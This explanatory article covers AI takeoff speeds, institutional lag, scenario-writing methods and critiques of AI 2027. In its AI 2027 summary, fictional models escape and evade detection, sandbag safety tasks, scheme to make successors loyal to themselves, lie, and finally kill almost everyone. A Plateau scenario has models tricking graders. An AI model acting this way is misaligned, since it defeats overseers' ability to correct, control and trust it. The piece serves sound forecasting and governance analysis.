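# Fast AI takeoff scenarios and the slower pace of institutions

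## What do "fast takeoff" and "institutional lag" mean?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, unless an author defines the term differently. Institutional lag is the delay between a change in what AI can do and the matching change in laws, organisations, markets and professional rules. Some forecasts, including the 2025 scenario AI 2027, combine the two, with AI improving enormously within months while governments and companies carry on at something like their usual speed. But either can occur without the other, and the ideas developed separately. Mathematicians and philosophers developed the idea of takeoff by thinking about machines that design machines, while the idea of lag came from a sociologist who was thinking about forests and factory accidents.

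### Takeoff

As early as 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing expected that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

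The argument doesn't specify how long a round of improvement would take, so it might be a week or thirty years. Progress also wouldn't necessarily speed up just because each machine could design a better one. If every improvement is much harder to find than the last, the process slows or stalls. Good did predict when the first such machine would arrive. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist, quotes Good as thinking it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good's timeline, meaning the forecast of when a milestone arrives. It leaves open how fast progress would be afterwards.

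People still confuse when human-level AI will arrive with how fast takeoff will be. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2060 followed by a one-week takeoff, or in 2028 followed by a twenty-year takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that the median AI researcher in a 2022 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task in 2060, and that a similar survey a year later gave 2047. Moving the date forward thirteen years in a single year is a large change in timelines, but by itself it is no evidence about takeoff speed.

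Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Weak forms of this loop are ordinary. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google. Suppose Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster. If its own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the internet, the company saves 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvements about 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback this weak hardly matters. It starts to matter near what Bostrom calls "crossover", the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than other people's.

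Sarma and colleagues set nearly the same threshold, AI that automates all or nearly all of AI research and development. They also note that in February 2026 OpenAI described its model GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself". That is a real contribution to the loop, but it falls well short of their threshold.

Bostrom also gave the best-known classification of takeoff speeds. The passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The speed determines how much people could do during the transition. Over decades, a country can pass a law, replace it if it fails, and build new agencies. Over several months, it has to rely on the agencies and legal powers it already has. Over a few days, everything depends on precautions taken beforehand. Bostrom thought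 a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. The guide's author was not persuaded, mainly because the book gives little reason to think that a single project would come to contribute about as much to its own improvement as the rest of the world does.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measured takeoff by its effect on the economy. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by recent standards. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3%, roughly the recent norm, world output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the better one. He therefore thought very powerful AI would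 transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI existed, probably years before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a sudden takeoff, disagreed in a written exchange with Christiano in 2021. Yudkowsky expected almost no economic acceleration before a sudden end.

The research group AI Impacts generalised Christiano's test in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. It searched estimates of world output, which go back to long before agriculture, for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found one case between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse. A fast takeoff in this sense would therefore have precedents, but none from the last five thousand years.

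*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* uses a toy calculation to show that perfectly smooth AI progress can count as a fast takeoff under this test. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, human output stays constant, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so total output grew from about 101% to 200% of human output over those four years, just short of doubling. The result is sensitive to the growth rate. If AI output grows two-and-a-half-fold each year, the economy nearly triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, well above the doubling required for a slow takeoff.

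*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using world output to measure takeoff speed. One good reason to agree is that output rises only when people put AI to work, so slow adoption alone can turn a slow takeoff into a fast one on Christiano's definition. If hospitals, banks and ministries take ten years to adopt a technology that its developers transform in three, no four-year doubling comes first, and the takeoff counts as fast only because institutions were slow.

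Gradual progress can also be quick because AI can speed up AI research. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which early AI systems speed up this research a little, later ones speed it up more, and near-human systems do most of the research. In this model, the last stages go by much faster than the first without any sudden insight, so progress can be continuous without being slow.

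So "fast" is an unreliable word. A takeoff might last eighteen months and happen mostly inside one company, with the world economy growing at 4% a year until near the end and then doubling within a year. That takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's categories but fast by Christiano's. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes the textbook point that slow takeoff gives institutions time to adapt, but on Christiano's definition that may be only a few years.

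### Institutional lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed that the parts of a society change at different rates. Inventions usually come first, and the laws, customs and organisations that depend on them follow. This interval is called cultural lag, and the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* describes it as a period of disequilibrium.

Ogburn tried to measure the lag, mainly using the case of compensation for injured workers. When most people worked with simple tools, accidents were few, and it was tolerable for an injured worker to have to sue whoever had been negligent. Machine industry made accidents common, and American courts allowed employers strong defences, such as that a fellow worker had caused the injury. Ogburn judged that the country needed automatic compensation by some time between 1850 and 1870 but didn't get it until around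 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. The change was quick once it began. No state had a working general compensation law before 1910, and 42 of the 48 had one by January 1922.

The weak point in such a measurement is the starting date. The date a law took effect is on record, but someone has to judge when it should have taken effect, and Ogburn had to reconstruct that date from occupation figures and later accident rates. Anyone who claims that AI law is five years behind is likewise judging which law would have been right and when enough was known to write it.

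That last difficulty is the subject of a second classic argument, by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He wrote in 1980, in a passage quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. The dilemma arises because nobody can tell early on which harms will appear. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that, by the time they do, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it and obstruct control.

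Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless, and he offered a good deal of practical advice. He suggested keeping several technical options alive, so that society does not come to depend on any one of them, and preferring decisions that people can correct later at tolerable cost. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

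Legal scholars have their own version, the "pacing problem". The name comes from a project at Arizona State University that led to a book by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Its introduction uses the example of privacy law, where legislators write rules for the information technology of the time, and the technology then changes so that the wording no longer covers it. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that technology is accelerating while legislation, regulation and the courts are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. The claim that law is slowing down is the bolder one, and legislatures sometimes move fast once they start, as they did with Ogburn's example of compensation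 laws.

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* seems wrong to treat Collingridge's dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem. A parliament that could legislate overnight would have solved the pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know, early on, what to legislate.

### Four clocks

Forecasts about AI often seem to conflict when they are about different events. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, both of whom could be right. Their review distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in widely available products and workflows and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. Comparing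 AI with institutions requires a slightly different division, into four timelines, because companies use their own models before releasing them and laws follow their own timetable.

The capability clock shows what the best existing AI system can do, whoever has it. The internal deployment clock shows how much AI companies use their own models in their work, including unreleased models. Recursive self-improvement would happen in this internal work, where outsiders see least. Sarma and colleagues think that the companies are best placed to track how far AI has automated their research, but that competition and fear of regulation may make them reluctant to share the figures.

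The diffusion clock measures how far a technology has spread into everyday use, including the reorganisation of work that makes it useful. Comparing ChatGPT's early growth with the spread of electricity provides weaker evidence of AI's exceptional speed than it appears to, because the figures measure different things. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that figure counts people who tried the product. American manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains, which reflects how much factories had to rebuild.

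Laws, regulations, court decisions and professional standards can also fall behind AI development, as can the advice that rule-makers rely on. The International AI Safety Report, an annual expert assessment, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates that year.

Takeoff concerns the first two clocks, and institutional lag is how far diffusion and rules trail behind them. A lag can therefore occur without a takeoff. American industry grew over generations, yet accident law still fell half a century behind. Germany and Austria responded to much the same machinery with compensation laws in the 1880s, about thirty years before most American states. The length of a lag depends on the institutions as well as the speed of the technology.

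In a takeoff, AI would advance further during the same institutional delay. Suppose a law takes three years to pass. At the ordinary rate, AI makes three years' worth of progress in that time. If AI's own help makes progress ten times faster, it makes thirty years' worth, even though the legislature works as quickly as before. To avoid falling that far behind, lawmakers would need to have rules ready in advance. Ogburn allowed that a society could adapt before an invention arrived, given enough planning and foresight, but Collingridge thought people lack foresight at that stage.

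## How are takeoff scenarios written, and how far can they be called forecasts?

Writing rules for a takeoff in advance requires a description of what one might look like. There are four main ways to produce one, and not all of them yield forecasts. A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, meant as a prediction even though some details are bound to be wrong. Governments and think tanks more often describe several possible futures and decline to say how likely each one is. A prescriptive scenario describes what would happen if a government followed its recommendations. Survey researchers mostly ask experts for probabilities instead of writing a story.

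### One future, period by period

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story that runs from the unreliable AI assistants of 2025 to superintelligence. It comes from a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. The team drew on trend extrapolations, comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, which are wargames where each player follows the goals of a particular role.

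The team says it wrote the first ending by repeatedly guessing what would happen next, without aiming for a particular outcome. It wrote the second to reach a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they tried for a while to write a version in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but couldn't find believable geopolitics that would allow it. In the hopeful ending they published, a slowdown of a few months happens to be enough. They thought the first, darker ending was more likely.

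The website also has numerical forecasts of computing power, timelines and takeoff speed, but according to Lifland, the story was only partly based on them. The team made the computing estimates early and used them directly in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explain the team's reasoning, because moving the story by a year, or making the takeoff twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast did help the team decide how far apart to place the milestones. An error in the timelines model therefore doesn't invalidate the story, but the model also gives the story less independent support than it appears to.

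Scenario writers also have to decide which surprises to include. Lifland points out that choosing the most likely event at every step leaves out too many. If there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary, the most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer using this method would never include such an event. But the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%, so the story would be calmer than most of the futures it is meant to represent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably has too few surprises, although each one gives critics something to attack.

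The authors included some details they thought unlikely. For example, they had to give the AI systems specific goals, and chose to have them value, as ends in themselves, things that are useful for almost any purpose. Lifland recalls giving that perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They included it because every other specific answer also seemed unlikely.

### The most likely year and the median year

The date in the title has caused more confusion than anything else in the scenario. A forecaster might give artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with smaller chances for each later year. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is near the end of 2029. This forecaster could honestly set a scenario in 2027 while seeing a 74% chance that AGI would not exist by the end of that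 year. Timelines often have this lopsided shape because a technology can't arrive before today but can arrive very late.

The numbers in that example are invented, but AI 2027 is a real case of the same kind. Its team considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, while their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*. Kokotajlo's median was also 2027 when the writing began. It moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept the story's original timeline. At the launch, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Do we really think things will move this fast? Sort of no." He added that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and that changing the date would have been annoying.

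Newspapers later reported that the team had postponed its doomsday. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several of them compared the old mode (the most likely date) with the output of a new model. That output was the date the model gives when every input takes its median value, which can differ a good deal from the median of the model's simulations. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. By AGI they mean roughly Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

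The newspapers correctly reported that the team's dates had moved by years, but they wrongly suggested that the team had once been confident of 2027. The team was partly responsible for the confusion, because it put the year in the title and left the qualification in a footnote until November 2025.

### Ten likely steps

A scenario describes a sequence of events as well as a date, and the whole sequence is less likely than any uncertain step in it. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. A reader who accepts each step can easily finish about 90% convinced of the whole story, but its probability is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, it is about 12%.

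People misjudge how likely it is that several claims are all true, even when there are only two. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read a description of Linda, a politically active young woman. Most then judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the claim more vivid and convincing but less likely to be true.

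Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist long sceptical of large language models, argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the scenario is a work of fiction that persuades people through storytelling when it should have used probabilities. He thinks a serious analysis would have estimated the probability of each difficult step, such as making AI agents reliable, and weighed other possible futures. He also points out that the narrative skips over technical gaps. For example, where a reader might ask how the company built its next system, the story turns to the president and his advisers, who have just been briefed on it.

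Marcus then supposes that the dark ending depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance. Multiplying these chances gives about 4 in 100 billion, and he concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

This calculation is much weaker than the rest of his essay. He assumes for simplicity that the conditions are independent, but that assumption produces most of the result, because several of the later conditions would be much easier to meet if AI had already automated AI research. If the first condition keeps its 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have come true, the result is about 1 in 2,600, ten million times his figure. The calculation also covers only one route to losing control of AI. People might still lose control if AI systems had different goals from the ones in the story or governments made different choices,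 and the overall chance is the total across all these routes.

Marcus's point about dates is stronger. If good AI research agents arrive two years late, whatever depends on them will be late too. He exaggerates when he says that the team offers no alternatives. The scenario has a second ending, which he mentions in a footnote, and an appendix gives a range of dates for superhuman coding. He himself calls the appendix thoughtful, and notes that only one of its three forecasts gave even a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027.

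AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* accepts part of the criticism. It concedes that a narrative doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of and which they made up to be specific. It also concedes that describing an event in detail can make it seem likelier, because people rate events they can easily picture as more probable.

The main defence of these scenarios is that concrete steps let critics point to the one they reject. Marcus, for example, questions the step at which the fictional company improves its AI by training it on data generated by other AI systems. He argues that this works in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to check synthetic data about a war between India and Pakistan. This is a precise disagreement that evidence could settle, and a vague prediction of "transformative AI" would not have produced it. The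 detail helps people who argue with the scenario much more than those who simply read it and come away frightened.

Marcus also worries that stories of imminent AGI help AI companies raise money and encourage hawks in Washington and Beijing, speeding up the race their authors fear. The authors deny trying to make their prediction come true, but his complaint is about the story's effect, whatever they intended, and he does not measure that effect.

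### Several futures at once

A scenario matrix lays out several possible paths instead of following one. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sorts its futures by whether automated research makes AI capabilities grow rapidly or progress is gradual, and by whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. Its five scenarios range from a plateau to a takeoff, and each has two endings.

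CFG presents the scenarios in that grid but developed them in several steps. The team listed 25 factors that might matter for policy and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It then turned each factor into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. This gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. It drafted these year by year and revised them with a panel of 20 outside experts.

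The final set of scenarios depends heavily on which futures the team discarded. It dropped futures with a US–China arms race but no automated AI research, which it considered unrealistic. It also dropped futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models for free and no large-scale misuse follows. The team said it left out this second group because they were less useful to policymakers, not because they were unlikely. The share of scenarios that go badly is therefore not an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is, and CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it.

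CFG's original 25 factors included rapid uptake of AI, which matters for institutional lag. CFG left it out of the final nine because it treated uptake largely as a result of other things, such as what AI can do and how fierce the competition is. How closely uptake follows capability is one of the main disagreements among people who write about takeoff.

The British government uses a similar method. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds on a set of scenarios from 2023. For that earlier set, officials gave each of five major uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. They eliminated the incoherent ones, which left 13, and asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. For the June 2026 update, they separated job losses from AI adoption, on the grounds that these are different questions. There are now six uncertainties,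 each on a five-point scale: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

The officials gave no likelihoods either, and they deliberately assumed no policy response from the British government. That assumption is sensible for their purpose, because a department testing a policy needs a scenario that doesn't already include it. But it means that the problems in their takeoff scenario are not evidence that Britain would be slow to act. The officials also generally assumed that more capable AI brings more adoption, while warning that high capability could exist alongside low adoption if legal, organisational or cultural barriers persist. Anyone studying institutional lag would especially want that combination worked out.

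A scenario matrix is useful for checking whether a plan works in only one kind of future. It doesn't show which future to expect, and events can hardly prove it wrong, because it includes both a plateau and a takeoff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a similar set from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which judged all four of its classes of scenario for 2030 plausible, including one where progress stalls. "Plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a government would prepare quite differently for each.

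### Writing out how a policy would succeed

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released a second scenario, *AI 2040*, with a different purpose (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It recommends a plan in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The team doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but presents the consequences of adopting it as predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the team wrote the scenario so that America makes only good choices, while every other country pursues its own interests and tries to thwart America when it benefits from doing so.

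The rule is a reasonable way to test whether a plan could survive selfish rivals. With it, the writers also assume that Washington has no institutional lag, so the scenario does not forecast whether Washington would act in time.

The underlying method, called scenario scrutiny, is to take a policy and try to write a believable story in which it makes the world better. After each event, the writer asks what happens next, and whether every government and company is already doing what best serves its interests. If one of them isn't, the writer has to explain why. The writer then changes an assumption, for example by supposing that making AI safe is much harder than expected, and checks whether the policy still works.

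AI Futures Project says, for example, that it wanted the two countries in its scenario to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. While writing this, the team realised that neither side could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this became one of their policy priorities. If they had only written a list of recommendations, they could have called for a "verifiable agreement" without noticing that the technology was missing.

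They also test other people's proposals this way. Retraining programmes have helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but if AI can also do the new jobs, it isn't clear what they would retrain for. Legal liability for AI companies might prevent some reckless product launches, but it does little in a scenario where the danger comes from a model that a company uses only internally while a Chinese rival is two months behind. They acknowledge that liability may work well if the main danger is misuse by customers. How well a policy does in these tests therefore depends heavily on the scenario chosen.

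A policy that passes the test may still be a bad one. The team compares the test to asking a builder for blueprints, which helps to rule out unrealistic bids but doesn't oblige anyone to accept the rest. One reader of the essay objected that leaders often act on impulse, so it is a mistake to assume that countries follow their interests. AI Futures Project answered that it counts against a plan if it works only when a major power acts against its incentives, though a good argument that the power would do so could overcome this. Another reader observed that every scenario rests on an unstated assumption that somebody has the authority to pause, inspect or overrule. That seems the more serious objection for anyone interested in slow institutions, because a writer can have an agency act within a week just by saying so.

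### Asking experts what would follow

Surveys can attach probabilities to these questions. The most useful ones ask for conditional forecasts, estimates of what will happen if a stated condition holds. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) first asked people what they expected of the American economy, all things considered. They then described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked how likely each was and what people would forecast for the economy under each. The participants were 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, and 38 forecasters with very accurate records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

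The extra questions can reveal disagreements about AI that a single growth forecast would hide. For example, two economists might both expect growth of 2.5% a year, and 2% if AI progress isn't rapid. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance but thinks it would bring 7% growth, while the other gives it a 50% chance but thinks it would bring only 3%. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was about what very capable AI would do rather than how soon it would come. They also told participants that the three descriptions concerned what AI could do and that regulation or social norms might delay its use, which separates capability from diffusion.

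Forecasters can interpret the same condition differently even when it is carefully defined. METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 people with outstanding records in general forecasting about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The survey defined this as some two-year period before 2029 containing as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The AI experts generally took such an acceleration to imply AGI, while the general forecasters were split on whether it did, so when the two groups disagreed about the effects on society, they were partly answering different questions. The survey had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so it is more useful for designing future survey questions than for predicting what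 will happen.

Offering three ready-made futures is also a problem. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised another of the institute's surveys for making people choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress without a "none of these" option. Someone who expects less progress than even the slow description must still pick it as the nearest match. A 30% answer then means a 30% chance that the description will fit better than the other two, which is a weaker claim than a 30% chance that it will come true.

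Unlike the matrices, these surveys produce numbers that people can eventually check, but only for the condition that comes about. If AI progress turns out to be moderate, nobody will be able to check the forecasts for rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues note that too few forecasts in the field have resolved for anyone to judge which forecasters deserve trust. They advise governments to treat AGI forecasts as military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, preparing a response without first agreeing on the odds. They would also like more forecasts to be conditional on decisions. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

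## What happens in the main scenarios, and where do institutions fall behind?

Institutions fall behind in most scenarios of rapid AI progress, but which institutions do so varies. In AI 2027, Congress and America's allies learn about the most important AI systems months late. In a financial scenario that unsettled the stock market in February 2026, companies adopt AI as fast as they can, while lenders and the government fail to adjust.

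### AI 2027, step by step

The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure its acceleration with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. They think better algorithms, meaning better methods of turning computing power into ability, account for about half of AI progress. The supply of computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up AI progress as a whole about fivefold.

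| Date in the story | Best model inside OpenBrain | Progress multiplier | Best model OpenBrain sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

In 2025, AI agents can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and most people ignore them. By early 2026 OpenBrain is selling Agent-1, so its customers can use roughly the same AI as its own researchers. OpenBrain's security is typical of a technology company with 3,000 staff, and it has almost no defence against a hostile state. In mid-2026 China's leaders begin merging the country's AI companies into one project, which is about six months behind OpenBrain. By the end of 2026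 the American stock market has risen 30% in a year, junior programmers are struggling to find work, and 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington. The Department of Defense has started buying from OpenBrain, but its procurement rules slow this down.

The gap between internal and public models opens in January 2027. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, and the safety team finds that it might be able to escape, copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection. OpenBrain keeps it private, citing the danger, though it also wants to concentrate on its own research. About 200 employees, 50 officials and a number of Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. In February OpenBrain shows it to the White House. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, oppose the idea.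 The president only adds security requirements to the defence contract, too late to stop China stealing Agent-2.

By March, Agent-3 has automated coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. This only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because coding is just one part of research. In May the president sees an early version of Agent-3, but most officials, academics and journalists still underestimate what is happening, partly because so few of them have access. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British know nothing about Agent-3.

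In July, OpenBrain's American competitors release models close to what OpenBrain had in January. They also lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president is already on its side. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators get the model one week before the public. After retraining it on published data, they find it alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a biological weapon. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers, and 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain. In August, the White House accepts that AI now dominates AI research. It offers the public job training and unemployment insurance, tightens export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

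Each copy of Agent-4, finished in September, is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. But training has given Agent-4 goals of its own, and it intends to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and its results on some safety tasks improve, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. They write a memo, and in October a whistleblower gives it to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and one American in five calls AI the country's most important problem. The White House only then creates an Oversight Committee, in which officials and company executives manage OpenBrain together.

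The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is only two months behind. The story splits into different endings at the committee's vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of the committee and then of most senior officials. America and China fill special economic zones with robot factories, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

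In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but this lowers the multiplier to 20, from the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. Safer-1's successors become superintelligent in April 2028, under human control.

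In *AI 2027*, automated coding arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows nine months later, in December, in the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues call that pace roughly their median guess for the takeoff once coding is automated, but they think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he and others on the team expected automation to take longer, and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

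### Where the plot needs slow institutions

OpenBrain can hide Agent-2 because no rule requires it to report models it uses only internally. With such a rule, Congress could have known about Agent-2 in January, nine months before it learned about Agent-4 from a newspaper. The algorithmic progress made during a month of deliberation rises from three months' worth in January to more than four years' worth in September.

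Less obviously, a routine security failure in February helps decide the committee's vote on Agent-4 in October. Before the theft, China is about six months behind and losing ground. Afterwards it is two months behind, and that narrower gap is the main argument against stopping Agent-4. If the security requirements had arrived a year earlier, the committee might have had time to investigate without losing the lead.

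Congress and the courts get little attention in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that neither can stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and "too out of the loop". Being out of the loop seems to matter most. Once legislators hear about Agent-4, they issue subpoenas within the month, and many want to stop AI altogether. A legislature that reacts this quickly to a leaked memo might also have reacted to an official report, so the plot depends more on secrecy than on slow procedure.

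The committee hears the case against Agent-4 from the people who know it best, and the majority decides that losing to China is the bigger risk. The two endings differ because two members change their minds in one of them. Institutional lag doesn't explain this vote either. Faster institutions would have given the committee more time and better evidence, but it could still have chosen to race.

The government does some things quickly. It gets most of OpenBrain's staff through security clearance within two months, and later waives red tape so that factories can produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this would be faster than any past conversion of assembly lines, and justify it by having superintelligent AI direct the work. Their government moves at wartime speed when it competes with China but keeps its normal pace when it supervises OpenBrain. This difference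 is believable, but it is a political assumption, and their model of takeoff speed provides no evidence for it.

Even in the hopeful ending, the legislature never catches up, and people survive because a small group makes a good decision. The president uses emergency powers to move other companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials then controls superintelligent AI. When an election opponent proposes putting it under Congress, the vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow, and most voters accept this.

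### A quicker state, or slower AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, had described a similar scenario in which the government acts more forcefully. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argued that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that automated researchers could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 through something like the Manhattan Project, because he didn't believe it would let a start-up control superintelligence. In his scenario, the dangerous lag comes before that, while the companies still protect their secrets so poorly that China can steal them.

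Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 predict similar technology but different responses from the US government. In AI 2027, the president considers nationalisation in February 2027, puts it off, and in the race ending settles for seats on a committee. The government Aschenbrenner expects would learn of the danger earlier and have far more power over the work, but it would have the same reason to race.

The Centre for Future Generations shows that slow institutions can cause serious harm even without a takeoff. In its Plateau scenario, AI companies run short of good training data, and models learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Companies need years to build AI into complicated work. In one ending, investors lose interest, an "AI winter" begins, and most people have time to adapt. Doctors, for example, learn to check an AI's diagnosis before relying on it.

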